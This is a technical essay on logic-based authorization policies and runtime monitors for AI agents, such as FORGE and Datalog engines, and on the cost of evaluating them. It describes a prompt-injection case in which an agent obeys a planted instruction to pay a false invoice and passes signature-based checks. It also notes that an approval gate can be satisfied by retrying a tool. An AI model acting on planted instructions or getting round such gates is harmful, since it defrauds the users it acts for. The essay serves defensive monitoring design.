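No assertion can refer to the query's answer, so loops like the one between the two payments of one invoice can't arise. The restriction also prevents a party from signing a rule such as "anyone who isn't suspended may appoint a helper".

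The service's decision isn't monotone, so an attacker can still benefit from withholding a suspension notice. Conclusions can also lapse without a new assertion, because constraints can depend on the current time. Cassandra's rules have no `not`, but one requires a count to equal zero, which creates the same risk from withheld information.

*DKAL* (Gurevich and Neeman, 2008) builds on SecPAL. In SecPAL and its predecessors, statements have no specific recipient. DKAL lets parties direct statements to chosen recipients, which helps with confidentiality, and quote what others have told them. Its query algorithm stays within the same complexity bounds as SecPAL's. *DKAL 2* (Gurevich and Neeman, 2009) is a simpler version with a practical fragment that can be decided in linear time.

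### Biscuit, Zanzibar, Rego and Cedar

Biscuit is the closest to Binder of the policy systems now in use. It is an open-source format for access tokens that contain Datalog. The issuer signs a first block of facts and rules, and any holder can append another block without contacting the issuer. An appended block can restrict the token but not extend it, unless the service chooses to trust the block's facts. Before passing a payment token to the helper, the assistant could append a check that the amount is at most $300. Each block has its own revocation identifier, so a service can reject the helper's copy, and any copy made from it, while still accepting the assistant's token.

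Google's Zanzibar keeps permissions in one central database instead of signed statements. It stores relations between objects and users, such as "members of this group can view this folder". Groups can contain other groups, and Zanzibar follows these chains of membership itself. A request can also include a marker that requires data at least as recent as a given point, much as FORGE's sequence numbers do.

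Open Policy Agent's language, Rego, allows negation but not recursion, so its compiler rejects any rule that refers to itself, directly or through other rules. Policy writers can handle a fixed number of delegations with separate rules, or put the delegations in a graph and call a built-in function that finds everything reachable from a starting point. That function works for plain chains but helps less when each step depends on earlier ones, as with the number in Cassandra that shrinks at each delegation.

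Amazon's Cedar is narrower still, because its policies can only permit or forbid requests and can't define new relations such as `can`. Cedar does follow nested groups, so an application could put the helper in a group that has the assistant's permissions, but the application would then have to keep the group up to date. Cedar's advantage is that Amazon has formally verified its evaluation algorithm, as Palumbo and colleagues note.

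### What a signature leaves out

Suppose the helper reads a vendor's document with a planted instruction to pay a false invoice, and follows it. None of the four statements in Maria's example has changed, so the service still derives `can(helper, pay_invoice)` and accepts the payment. `says` records who signed a statement, not what influenced the signer. If the vendor had sent the instruction straight to the service, it would have had no effect because no rule accepts statements from the vendor, but this request carries the helper's signature.

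Palumbo and colleagues make the same distinction between FORGE and these systems, whose decisions depend mainly on identity, group membership and attributes of the resource. Li and colleagues had already listed history as a topic for future work in 2002, mentioning the Chinese Wall policy, under which someone who has seen one company's files may not see a competitor's.

Some authorization languages keep track of what has happened. In a SecPAL example, one bank manager initiates a payment and a different one must authorize it. The program that guards the payment adds a fact recording who initiated it, but the policy doesn't specify this update. *A Logic for State-Modifying Authorization Policies* (Becker and Nanz, 2007) moves such updates into the policy, so that a granted request can change the facts on which later decisions depend. Becker's later *Specification and Analysis of Dynamic Authorisation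 Policies* adds bulk deletions, negation, and a planning method that checks whether any sequence of requests could lead to a given state. Garg and Pfenning's *Stateful Authorization Logic* combines `says` with system state and explicit time, and applies the result to rules for sharing sensitive information among US intelligence agencies.

A trace database needs no update rule for the bank example, because the initiation is already a recorded event. But nobody can delete events from a trace, so revocation must also be an event, and the rule for a valid grant must check that no revocation came before the candidate action.

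### One rule for role, agent and approval

FORGE's policy for the drug-safety system joins the two kinds of condition. The system, called MALADE, uses five specialized agents to assess whether a class of drugs affects a health outcome. One of them, FDAHandler, fetches drug labels from the US regulator's database. Adapted to the notation used here, the rule is:

```
allow(A) :- candidate(A), queries(A, "api.fda.gov"),
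            has_role("fda-access"),
            current(M), sent_by_agent(M, "FDAHandler"),
            depends_same_agent(M, R), approves_fda_usage(R).

approves_fda_usage(R) :- output(R, C), call(C, register_fda_usage),
                         is_confirmation(R).
```

The role comes from the credentials of the user the system is working for. Binder or RT could supply this sort of condition. M is the message that led to the request, and it must come from FDAHandler. The last two conditions search M's history for a confirmed registration by the same instance of the agent. A new session begins each time another agent gives FDAHandler a drug to look up.

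An agent can query the database only if it is approved and the user it acts for has the right role.

The rule ignores the arguments of the registration call, so an approval isn't tied to a particular drug and holds for every query in the session. FDAHandler gets the approval by calling a tool, and after a denial FORGE tells it to keep calling the tool until it succeeds. The approval therefore shows that the agent followed the procedure, but doesn't show that anyone considered the request. The rule also doesn't provide for withdrawing an approval, so an administrator who wanted to stop a session midway would have to remove the user's role, which takes effect only when the user's credentials reflect the change.

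## What a violation query costs to evaluate

An agent has to wait while FORGE evaluates a rule like the one for FDAHandler, but an auditor searching a month of stored traces can let the search run overnight. In both cases, evaluation time depends on the length of the traces and how the rules are written.

Data complexity measures how the time or memory needed to evaluate a query grows with the trace while the rules stay fixed. It fits most monitors, because a company may revise its policy every few months while a busy agent adds an event to its trace every few seconds. Combined complexity also accounts for growth in the rules. It matters when a service accepts rules from outside, as with Binder's certificates or Biscuit's tokens, because a hostile sender could deliberately write a rule that is slow to evaluate. Moshe Vardi introduced both measures in 1982.

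### Worst cases

| Kind of rules | Fixed rules, growing trace | Rules and trace both grow |
|---|---|---|
| One rule without negation or recursion | in AC⁰ | NP-complete |
| Several rules with stratified negation but no recursion | in AC⁰ | PSPACE-complete |
| Recursive rules | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Recursive rules over relations with a limited number of columns | P-complete | NP-complete |

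PSPACE limits a program to polynomial memory, and EXPTIME limits it to exponential time. AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with polynomially many gates. Evaluating a fixed rule without recursion is in AC⁰ because one layer of gates can test every assignment of events in parallel, and the next can combine the results. *Queries with Guarded Negation* (2012) derives this bound from the fact that such rules translate into first-order logic.

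For fixed recursive rules, the number of variables sets the exponent of the polynomial. As Krötzsch (2016), in *Expressive Power and Complexity of Datalog*, calculates, a rule with m variables has N^m instances over N values, and an engine can evaluate rules without variables in linear time. P-complete means that every other polynomial-time problem reduces to this one. A single recursive rule is enough for that:

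```
ready(X) :- needs(X, Y, Z), ready(Y), ready(Z).
```

This rule makes a task ready when both tasks it needs are ready, given some tasks that are ready from the start. Krötzsch uses a rule of this form to evaluate any set of variable-free rules stored as data. Most researchers doubt that parallel hardware can speed up every such case by much. The taint rule is easier to parallelize because each step uses only one earlier `tainted` fact.

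When the rules are part of the input, even one rule can be hard to evaluate. Suppose a rule has a variable for each of k agents and requires every pair to have exchanged messages. Matching it means finding k agents who have all exchanged messages with each other, which is the clique problem. *Counting Answers to Existential Questions* (2019) gives this as the reason evaluation is NP-hard. *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming* credits the NP-completeness result to Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin, who published it in 1977.

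Evaluating a Datalog query can take exponential time because relations can have many columns. If `bit` holds the values 0 and 1, the rule `r(X1, ..., X30) :- bit(X1), ..., bit(X30)` derives more than a billion facts from two. The proof that Datalog is EXPTIME-complete uses such facts as binary numbers to count the steps of a Turing machine that runs in exponential time.

Relations over traces have few columns, and none of the six in the flat schema has more than three. Eiter, Faber and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity results for answer set programming with bounded predicate arities and implications*, show that a fixed limit on columns lowers the complexity of plain Datalog to NP-complete. The engine can then derive only polynomially many facts, so every derivation is short enough to write down and check. Matching long rule bodies is still hard. Stratified negation makes the problem somewhat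 harder, because the engine must also establish at each level that no match exists. A service that accepts outside rules should therefore limit the number of variables in a rule as well as the number of columns.

### Three events in ten thousand

A polynomial cost can still be far too high. Take a rule against sending an email after reading the inbox and then opening a file:

```
violation(Z) :- call(X, read_inbox), event(X, S, P),
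                call(Y, read_file),  event(Y, S, Q), P < Q,
                call(Z, send_email), event(Z, S, R), Q < R.
```

For a session with 10,000 events, and an engine that performs ten million steps a second, the cost depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every assignment of X, Y and Z | 10¹² | 28 hours |
| Try only events in increasing order | about 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 4.6 hours |
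| Read the trace once and keep two flags | 10⁴ | 1 millisecond |

The analyzer that Balunović and colleagues describe tries every assignment. The method with two flags does the following at each event:

1. If the event sends an email and the second flag is on, report a violation.
2. If the event opens a file and the first flag is on, turn on the second flag.
3. If the event reads the inbox, turn on the first flag.

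The flags identify every offending email but don't list every matching triple. A session with 3,333 inbox reads, followed by 3,333 file reads and then 3,333 emails, would have about 37 billion matching triples, too many for any method to list quickly. The query avoids this problem because, with the head `violation(Z)`, it returns only the emails.

Ordinary engines also check fewer assignments than the first two rows suggest, because they can look up events by tool name. If each of the three tools accounts for 100 of the 10,000 events, only a million assignments remain. But no known method removes the exponent for every rule. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, in *On the Complexity of Database Queries* (1997), conclude that the size of the query is "inherently in the exponent" of the running time.

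A join on a value needs more than two flags. Let `email(E, A, P)` mean that event E, at position P, sends an email to address A. This rule fires on the third email to the same address:

```
violation(Z) :- email(X, A, P), email(Y, A, Q), P < Q,
                email(Z, A, R), Q < R.
```

An index, which maps each address to its emails, lets the engine compare only emails that share an address. Suppose 10,000 emails go to 1,000 addresses, ten to each. The ten emails at each address form 120 triples in increasing order, so the engine tries 120,000 assignments in total instead of 167 billion. If all the emails go to one address, the index saves nothing. Keeping a separate count for each address would still take only one lookup per email, and an author can get the same result with an aggregate.

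### Rules shaped like a tree

Many joins are slow because the engine builds combinations that it later throws away. Suppose a company wants to find every session that opened the same file as a compromised session:

```
exposed(S) :- opened(S, F), opened(T, F), compromised(T).
```

If 1,000 sessions have opened the staff handbook and none is compromised, an engine that works from left to right builds a million pairs of sessions and then discards them all. Starting from `compromised` would avoid this, but some rules have no good starting point.

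Mihalis Yannakakis published an algorithm in 1981 that avoids the waste for every acyclic rule. A rule is acyclic if its conditions fit into a tree in which, for each variable, the conditions that mention it are connected. The rule above forms a chain, with `opened(T, F)` in the middle. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Build the tree and choose one condition as its root.
2. Work from the leaves to the root, deleting every row that matches nothing in the condition below it.
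3. Work back from the root to the leaves, deleting rows that match nothing above them.
4. Join the remaining rows.

With `opened(S, F)` as the root, step 2 first deletes all the rows for T because no session is compromised, then all the rows for S because no file is left to match. This takes a few thousand operations instead of a million.

After step 3, every remaining row belongs to at least one complete match. Evaluation takes O(N + OUT) time in total, where N is the size of the input and OUT is the size of the output. *Debunking the Myth of Join Ordering* (2025) equates this with the time needed to scan the input and write the output. Violation queries can often stop after step 2. If the head contains only variables from the root condition, the rows that remain at that point give the answer.

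Despite this guarantee, no mainstream database system uses the algorithm, according to *Database Theory in Action* (Koutris, Vansummeren and colleagues, 2026). In one set of experiments, it sped up the slowest queries, but queries took 2.4 times as long on average as they did with ordinary joins. The extra passes need extra lookup tables, often for the largest relations. Koutris and colleagues describe newer variants that reduce this overhead, including one that performs an ordinary join but deletes a row as soon as it leads to a failed lookup.

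Some rules don't form a tree. This one finds emails that depend on a document both directly and through a summary:

```
both_ways(M) :- edge(D, T), edge(T, M), edge(D, M).
```

If a graph has 10,000 edges, half leading into one event and half leading out of it, joining the first two conditions produces 25 million rows. But the whole rule has at most two million matches in any graph of this size. If we call an event busy when more than 100 edges leave it, fewer than 100 events are busy. Trying each busy event as T with every edge from D to M takes at most a million steps. If T isn't busy, each edge from D to T continues in at most 100 ways, which adds at most another million. By the same argument, a graph with m edges has at most 2m^1.5 matches, and an engine that splits the work this way takes about that many steps.

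### Comparing positions

Yannakakis's algorithm joins on equal values, but most trace rules also compare positions. The inbox rule requires only a small change to the algorithm. Step 2 keeps a file read if it comes after the session's earliest inbox read, so the engine needs to store only that one position. The two flags serve the same purpose.

*Conjunctive Queries with Theta Joins Under Updates* (2019) extends the trees to allow comparisons between a condition and its parent. According to *The complexity of acyclic conjunctive queries revisited*, comparisons don't raise the data complexity if each stays within one condition or links two neighbors in the tree, with at most one per pair of neighbors. A rule about a payment that is both later and larger than another breaks this limit. It needs two comparisons between the same pair, because the earliest payment may not be the smallest. *Beyond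 Equi-joins* (2021) handles such combinations, finding the first few answers in slightly more than linear time, whereas traditional methods may build up to n^ℓ intermediate rows for a join of ℓ relations.

Comparisons between distant parts of the tree are harder to evaluate. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis found that acyclic queries with "not equal" conditions can be evaluated without raising the data size to a power that grows with the query size, but that those with "less than" conditions in general cannot.

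### Paths through a dense graph

FORGE's dependency graph is dense because Palumbo and colleagues link each model reply to every message in its input. If a single conversation has 10,000 events that alternate between tool calls and outputs, the graph has about 25 million edges. An author could define influence between every pair of events:

```
depends(X, Y) :- edge(X, Y).
depends(X, Z) :- depends(X, Y), edge(Y, Z).
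```

This derives about 50 million facts. To find them, the engine goes through some 83 billion combinations of X, Y and Z in the second rule, because almost every pair of events is connected in thousands of ways. The one-column relation `tainted` takes much less work to compute, because it holds at most 10,000 facts and the engine needs to follow each of the 25 million edges at most once.

A monitor usually needs even less, because it checks only the candidate action. It can search backward from that action and stop at the first untrusted event. In a single conversation, every earlier event is a direct dependency of the candidate, so the search checks at most 10,000 edges. With several agents, the search follows longer paths but can skip unrelated conversations. If twenty agents have separate conversations of 500 events each, the whole graph has about 1.25 million edges, but the history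 of one agent's action contains only about 62,500.

These figures are for a single check. A monitor that runs the check before every tool call repeats the full evaluation each time unless it can update earlier results, which Palumbo and colleagues list as a future extension.

### FORGE's decision times

Palumbo and colleagues measured FORGE on eight airline tasks from τ²-Bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the server, including queuing and waiting for graph updates. The median was 0.72 milliseconds when measured from the agent's program, so most of the delay probably came from communication and the Python code around the agent.

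FORGE made about 24,000 decisions a second in a separate throughput test, which repeatedly replayed 998 authorization requests recorded from 128 sessions. The policy engine had already warmed up. The graph stayed fixed, so the figure excludes the time needed to update it. It also excludes model calls, tool execution and the monitoring code in the agent's program.

The recorded sessions averaged fewer than eight requests each, so the results don't establish how FORGE performs after thousands of events. If the whole 0.19 milliseconds were rule evaluation, a session a hundred times longer would raise that time to 19 milliseconds with linear growth, 1.9 seconds with quadratic growth, and more than three minutes with cubic growth. The airline policy has several dozen rules, but the benchmark has only one agent per conversation, so it doesn't test long chains of influence between agents. A median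 also reveals little about the slowest decisions, which matter most to a waiting agent.

For short sessions, though, the decision time is negligible. The average airline run took 67.1 seconds without FORGE and 70.7 seconds with it. Even a hundred decisions at 0.72 milliseconds each would account for only 0.07 of the extra 3.6 seconds. The rest could come from random variation or from additional model calls after FORGE blocked an action. In the drug-safety system, Palumbo and colleagues attribute an increase from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds to blocked requests and retries, so a denial can add thousands of times as much time as the decision itself takes.

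Detectors can also take far longer to run than the logic. In Palumbo and colleagues' test with the planted instruction, a scenario with several model calls took 5.3 seconds without FORGE, or roughly a second per call. At that speed, one use of `llm_check` would take as long as 5,000 median decisions at the server. The semidefinite program for combining probabilities would take as long as about 1,200 such decisions, based on its average time on shell commands.

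The time spent running a detector also depends on where the author puts it in the query. Suppose a rule pairs each of 100 documents with each of 100 later emails, and calls a model to check the document in every pair. Without caching, this could take 10,000 calls, or nearly three hours at one second per call. Storing the model's answer for each document as a fact takes 100 calls.

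## How engines evaluate the rules, at once and step by step

Much of the work in checking a trace is repetition. A simple engine derives the same facts again in every round, and a simple monitor searches the same history again before every tool call. Engines built for program analysis largely avoid the repetition between rounds. To avoid repeating the search before each call, a monitor has to update its earlier results, which is harder when the policy contains negation or totals.

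### Program analysis in Datalog

A points-to analysis works out which objects each variable in a program may refer to. If a program creates an object, stores it in `x` and then runs `y = x`, both variables may refer to that object:

```
points_to(V, O) :- new(V, O).
points_to(V, O) :- assign(V, W), points_to(W, O).
```

These rules have the same form as the taint rules, with `assign` in place of `edge`. Fields make the recursion harder because, for an instruction such as `to = base.f`, the analysis must determine which objects `base` may refer to and what their field `f` may contain, and both depend on `points_to`. Security analysts use similar rules to trace user input through a program to a database query or a shell command. The tables can be huge. Researchers who used to write such analyses by hand found it much easier to change a few rules and leave the search to an engine.

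Three systems made this approach practical:

- **bddbddb.** A precise analysis treats a method separately for every chain of calls that can lead to it, and a large Java program can have 10¹⁴ such chains. In 2004, John Whaley and Monica Lam stored these relations as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that share repeated patterns. Their engine, bddbddb, analyzed the largest of their test programs in under 20 minutes.
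- **Doop.** Martin Bravenboer and Yannis Smaragdakis went back to ordinary tables with carefully chosen indexes in 2009. Their framework for Java, Doop, was more than 15 times as fast as Paddle, a tool based on decision diagrams, at one standard analysis with identical definitions.
- **CodeQL.** GitHub's tool for finding security flaws compiles its queries into a form of Datalog. In 2023, Tamás Szabó built a prototype that updates CodeQL's results after a code change, and measured update times proportional to the size of the change.

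### Semi-naive evaluation

The round-by-round method in the first worked example is called naive evaluation, because each round applies the rules to all known facts. Semi-naive evaluation requires each match of a recursive rule to use at least one fact from the previous round. For taint, the engine in effect runs this rule, where `latest` holds the events that became tainted in the previous round:

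```
tainted(Y) :- edge(X, Y), latest(X).
```

It adds the results to `tainted`, and those that are new become the next `latest`. On the chain from e0 to e6, the recursive rule then matches three times instead of nine:

| Round | Naive matches | Semi-naive matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | e3→e4 | e3→e4 |
| 3 | e3→e4, e4→e5 | e4→e5 |
| 4 | e3→e4, e4→e5, e5→e6 | e5→e6 |
| 5 | e3→e4, e4→e5, e5→e6 | none |

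For a chain of 10,000 tainted events, naive evaluation makes about 50 million matches and semi-naive evaluation about 10,000.

A rule with two recursive conditions needs two versions, because a new fact could match either one. The rule that makes a task ready when both tasks it needs are ready becomes:

```
ready(X) :- needs(X, Y, Z), latest_ready(Y), ready(Z).
ready(X) :- needs(X, Y, Z), ready(Y), latest_ready(Z).
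```

If both tasks became ready in the same round, both versions find the match. Engines can avoid the duplicate by restricting `ready(Y)` in the second version to facts from earlier rounds.

### Indexes and the order of conditions

The semi-naive taint rule starts from an event X and looks up the edges that leave it, so the engine needs an index on the first column of `edge`. A rule that searches backward from an email needs one on the second column. Each index takes memory, and the engine must update it for every new fact.

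Soufflé chooses its indexes automatically and uses one index for several kinds of lookup where it can. Suppose some rules look up `event(E, S, P)` by event, others by session, and others by session and position. Two sorted copies of the table are enough for all three lookups. One is sorted by E first, and the other by S and then P, which keeps each session's events together and in order.

The order of conditions in a rule doesn't change its answer, but it can greatly change the running time. In *FlowLog*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced an engine of the same name and compared it with Soufflé, which joins conditions in the order they are written. They tried 91 orders for recursive rules from three large programs, leaving out orders that would pair unrelated tables. FlowLog finished on all 91, but Soufflé failed to finish within 15 minutes on 23 of them.

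For each rule, FlowLog chooses the plan whose worst join involves the fewest different variables, because that number limits how large the intermediate table can get. Before joining, it also deletes rows that match nothing, as Yannakakis's algorithm does, but it extends this to rules that don't form a tree. In one medical program where the planner couldn't find a better order, this filtering helped reduce the time from 186 to 86 seconds and peak memory from 144 to 47 gigabytes.

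*FlowLog* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a slow join order in Doop, in which one join turned 8.36 million rows into 403 million. Going back to the engine's own order cut the running time from 6.5 to 2.2 seconds for one Java program and from 220 to 9.8 seconds for another.

The order of a rule's conditions matters for agent policies too, because a slow rule still gives correct verdicts in a short test. Palumbo and colleagues used a language model to translate written policies into Datalog and then reviewed the rules by hand. A reviewer who checks only what a rule means could easily miss an order that makes the rule slow after a few thousand events.

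### Compiling the rules

Soufflé compiles a set of rules into a C++ program. It first translates the rules into instructions for an abstract machine, which runs the semi-naive loop using basic table operations, and then translates those instructions into C++. The program is specialized for these rules, so it doesn't have to work out at run time how many columns a relation has or which index to use. *Making Formulog Fast* (2024) describes this as the recipe for fast Datalog engines that emerged over the previous decade.

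Jordan, Scholz and Subotić (2016), in *Soufflé*, reported running a points-to analysis of OpenJDK, the standard Java library, in 35 seconds on a desktop computer. An earlier system had drawn attention for doing the same analysis in under a minute.

Compilation also takes time, about 10 seconds for a small program and 30 for Doop, according to Zhao and colleagues. Soufflé can interpret the rules instead, which they found was generally about 1.5 times slower. If that ratio held for a policy that takes 0.2 milliseconds per decision when compiled, interpreting it would add 0.1 milliseconds per decision, and a 10-second compilation would save time only after 100,000 decisions.

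A monitor's operator may want to change the rules more often than that. SASY's *Quick Start*, part of the documentation for the software that includes FORGE, shows how to replace a policy while the system runs. Compilation is harder to avoid for functions outside the logic. According to SASY's *Translate a Policy*, its translation service produces a Datalog file and a C++ file of functions that check content.

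### Asking about one action

Semi-naive evaluation finds every tainted event, although a monitor usually needs to know about only one. The magic sets technique, which François Bancilhon and colleagues published in 1986, rewrites the rules so that the engine derives only facts that could matter to a given question. For the taint of a candidate action, the result looks like this:

```
wanted(A)  :- candidate(A).
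wanted(X)  :- wanted(Y), edge(X, Y).
tainted(X) :- wanted(X), untrusted(X).
tainted(Y) :- wanted(Y), edge(X, Y), tainted(X).
```

The first two rules collect the candidate and its history by following edges backward, and the others apply the taint rules inside that history. This saves work when many agents have separate conversations, because the engine can skip the conversations that didn't influence the action. It saves nothing in the running example, because e6 depends on all six earlier events.

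The rewriting is automatic and works for any recursive relation, so policy authors don't have to program a backward search. Negation complicates it, because the added conditions can make a relation depend on its own negation even if the original policy was stratified. The engine then has to leave some relations unrestricted. FlowLog doesn't use magic sets yet. In an earlier version of their paper, Palumbo and colleagues built a similar restriction into the definition of a policy. A policy's verdict depends only on the proposed action and its "backward slice", the part of the graph that leads to that action.

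### One large batch or many small questions

Soufflé's designers assumed that the rules stay the same while the facts change, and that the program runs on a large machine with many processor cores. They also assumed that static analysis needs no permanent storage and no protection against simultaneous updates. A monitor works under different conditions:

| | Program analysis | Agent monitor |
|---|---|---|
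| Input | all facts at once | a few facts per event |
| Question | all results | one verdict |
| Acceptable time | seconds to hours | a fraction of a second |
| Storage | until the analysis ends | must survive a restart |
| Simultaneous updates | none | frequent with several agents |

Semi-naive evaluation, indexes and magic sets also work well for agent traces, but speed records for large batches are less informative. On one analysis with 1.2 gigabytes of input, Soufflé spent 54 of about 70 seconds loading facts into its tables. A monitor that loaded the trace from disk for each decision would also spend most of its time loading, so it needs to keep the facts in memory.

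How much parallel hardware helps depends on the size of the query. FlowLog was the fastest engine in 36 of 41 tests by Zhao and colleagues with 64 threads, but in only 21 with four. Splitting a small query across many threads can take longer than answering it on one, so it is better for a monitor to run separate checks in parallel than to split each one.

### Joining only the new event

Consider a policy that pairs two events, such as reading the inbox and later sending an email. An engine that tries every pair each time an event arrives makes k² tests at step k. If it tries only pairs that contain the new event, it makes about k:

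| Method | Tests at step 10,000 | Tests over the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck every pair | 10⁸ | about 3.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Join only the new event with earlier ones | 10⁴ | about 5 × 10⁷ |

At ten million tests a second, the session takes about nine hours with the first method and five seconds with the second. Joining only the new event is again semi-naive evaluation, which here treats the facts about that event as the latest round.

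The examples in Invariant's early guide pass the complete list of messages to `monitor.check` each time. A straightforward implementation would search the whole list again on every call, but one that stored earlier matches could avoid some of that work, so the interface alone doesn't show how much is repeated. The later interface separates past events from pending ones, which lets the engine skip matches that contain only past events.

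Positive rules are easy to update because they are monotone and the trace only grows, so the engine can keep every fact it has derived. Taint is especially simple. Every new edge leads into the new event, so the engine only has to check whether any of that event's direct dependencies is tainted. With 500 events per conversation, this takes at most 499 lookups, while a fresh backward search might follow 62,500 edges. If an edge arrives late, the engine may have to mark an old event as tainted and update later events, but it never has to remove a fact.

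### Removing a conclusion

Negation and totals force an engine to remove conclusions. When a receipt for `e9` arrives, the engine must remove `unreceipted(e9)`. FORGE's limit of 1,000 unscanned lines also requires removals. If an agent makes edits of 400, 450 and 300 lines, the total is 1,150 and the policy blocks the next edit. When a scan covers all three edits, the total falls to zero, and the engine must remove the old total and the block based on it.

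In 1993, Ashish Gupta, Inderpal Singh Mumick and V. S. Subrahmanian published two methods for updating derived facts when the input changes, derivation counting and delete-and-rederive. Derivation counting stores the number of ways each fact can be derived from others. When a fact disappears, the engine lowers the count of each fact derived from it and removes any whose count reaches zero.

Suppose the rule for `untrusted` also has the condition `not cleared(F)`, and the security team clears the vendor's document while e6 is waiting for a decision. In FORGE's denser graph, e6 depends directly on all earlier events, so it has three tainted dependencies. The counts for `tainted` change as follows:

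| Fact just removed | e3 | e4 | e5 | e6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| `untrusted(e3)` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| `tainted(e3)` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| `tainted(e4)` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `tainted(e5)` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The violation no longer has a derivation, so e6 may go ahead. If the internal file had also come from an untrusted source, e5 would have started with two derivations and e6 would have kept one.

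Counting works here because edges only lead forward in time, so an event's taint can never support itself. Delegated authority, however, can support itself. In the payment example, Maria authorizes the assistant in m1, and the corrected m2 lets the assistant authorize others as long as Maria authorizes the assistant. Suppose the assistant also signs a statement that authorizes itself. The fact `maria says can(assistant, pay_invoice)` now has two derivations: m1, and m2 applied to the assistant's statement and the fact itself. If Maria withdraws m1, the count falls from two to one. The engine wrongly keeps the fact, even though the policy is correct, and both the assistant and its helper can still make payments.

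Delete-and-rederive avoids this error:

1. Delete every fact that has a derivation leading back to m1. This removes Maria's authorization of the assistant, her authorization of the helper, and the resulting right of each agent to pay.
2. Check whether any deleted fact follows from the facts that remain. None does, because m2 needs Maria's authorization of the assistant.
3. Restore any facts found in step 2 and derive what follows from them.

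If the service also accepted authorizations from the company's treasurer, and the treasurer had authorized the helper, step 2 would find that derivation and the helper would keep its right.

Delete-and-rederive may delete many facts only to restore them. Suppose a conversation of 10,000 events begins with two untrusted documents and someone clears one. Delete-and-rederive removes the taint from almost every later event, then restores it because the other document is still untrusted. Counting would only lower the counts. A policy engine could sensibly use counting for the trace and delete-and-rederive for delegation and nested groups.

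### Changes as signed rows

Differential dataflow represents each change as a row with a time and a signed number of copies, so +1 adds a copy and −1 removes one. Joins multiply these numbers. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, four copies of a row in one table match three copies in another, which gives twelve copies of the result. If two more copies arrive in the first table, the engine passes on only the change, which is 2 × 3 = 6 additional copies. A separate operator reduces any positive number of copies to one wherever the rules need a set.

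For recursion, the time has two parts, the version of the input and the round. This solves the problem of the assistant that authorizes itself. In the original input, m1 supports Maria's authorization from round 1, and the assistant's own statement supports it only from round 2. When m1 disappears, the engine removes the authorization from round 1, and then the circular derivation in round 2 that depended on it.

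The engine has to store these changes by round, which takes memory. DDlog, which compiles Datalog into differential dataflow, used about 20 gigabytes of memory on a Doop analysis, while FlowLog used four. FlowLog also runs on differential dataflow, but it shares intermediate tables between rules and avoids building some of them. When it only has to evaluate a fixed input once, it records only that a row is present, not how many copies there are. It needs the counts if facts can disappear later.

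DBSP, which Mihai Budiu and colleagues published in 2023, gives a general way to turn a query into an incremental one. Start with a version that adds up all changes so far, runs the whole query, and subtracts the previous output from the new one. This is correct but as slow as starting over. DBSP then replaces each operation in the query with an equivalent one that works on changes. Filters can process the changes alone. A join of tables A and B becomes

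Δ(A ⋈ B) = (ΔA ⋈ B) + (A ⋈ ΔB) + (ΔA ⋈ ΔB),

where ⋈ stands for the join, Δ for a change, and A and B for the tables before it. If A holds a thousand payments, B a thousand approvals, and one new approval arrives, ΔA is empty and the engine only looks for payments that match the new approval.

DBSP processes changes in one sequence of steps, which suits a monitor that receives numbered updates. Differential dataflow allows more complicated time orderings. Both need extra state for aggregates. An engine can update a sum by subtracting the old value, but to update a maximum after the largest value disappears, it must have kept the other values.

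### FlowLog's update times and FORGE's workers

Yu and colleagues measured how long it took to update a Doop analysis of the web server Tomcat after a deletion. The analysis had derived 4,986,481 points-to facts. Deleting one instruction that loads a field removed one derived fact. The update took about 7 milliseconds, while a complete rerun took 2.23 seconds.

This is close to the best case for incremental evaluation, because the change had a single consequence. A change that affected most of the derived facts could take longer to process than a new run. The extra state also takes up memory even if nothing changes. FlowLog used about twice as much memory as Soufflé on Doop, but only about 1.1 times as much on a simplified version of Rust's borrow checker.

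FORGE has moved away from incremental evaluation for now. When it was called PCAS, it used DDlog to update its decisions as the graph grew. The current version uses a pool of workers, and the operator chooses how many. Each worker runs an evaluator derived from Soufflé on its in-memory copy of the graph. The service that records events also saves the graph to permanent storage each time it registers one.

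One plausible reason for the change is that DDlog uses a lot of memory and often takes over 100 seconds to compile even a small program, as Zhao and colleagues report. Palumbo and colleagues list incremental evaluation, possibly with FlowLog, as future work, and expect its overhead to be worthwhile only in long sessions. Postponing it seems right for the short customer-service sessions they measured, where decisions were already fast, but less clearly right for a coding agent that works for a day and makes thousands of tool calls.

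### Memory and what a monitor can discard

Long sessions also take up memory. At eight bytes per edge, the 25 million edges in a 10,000-event conversation take up 200 megabytes. Eight workers that each hold a copy need 1.6 gigabytes, plus space for indexes.

Most of the edges exist because each model reply depends on the whole conversation so far. A more compact encoding could represent each state of the conversation as a node that depends on the previous state and the message just added, and link each reply to one such node. The same 10,000 events would then need about 30,000 edges. The taint rules would give the same verdicts, because recursion follows the chain of states back to every message. Recursion adds no expressive power in a single conversation, but it can save a lot of space. Rules that refer to direct dependencies would need to be rewritten.

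The engine can also discard a fact once no future event could match it under the current policy. To enforce a limit on shell commands per minute, the engine needs only the last minute's commands. If no rule connects sessions, it can drop a session once that session closes permanently. For the rule against emailing the same person twice, it must keep each address but not every email. The monitors in the next section go further and store only a small summary of the past.

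For taint, the engine can safely keep a label on each event and discard the edges that led to it only if labels are permanent. If someone later cleared the vendor's document, the engine would need those edges to tell whether a label had another source. A new policy might also include a rule about websites visited earlier in the session, which needs facts that the engine may have discarded under the old policy. The complete log should therefore remain on disk even if the engine no longer holds it in memory.

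Storing detector answers avoids repeated calls, and the answers are small enough to keep for the whole session. A rule such as `wanted` can reduce calls further by limiting them to texts in the history of an action that the policy might block.

Storing the answers also lets an incremental engine remove conclusions reliably. Differential dataflow removes a conclusion by producing the same row with the opposite sign. If a language model answers "yes" when a document arrives and "no" when the engine processes its removal, the two changes don't cancel, and a conclusion about the removed document may remain. The monitor should store each answer with the exact text, the question and the detector's version, so that when the company installs a new detector, the engine can remove the old answers and add the new ones like any other change to the facts.

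## Runtime monitors that came before

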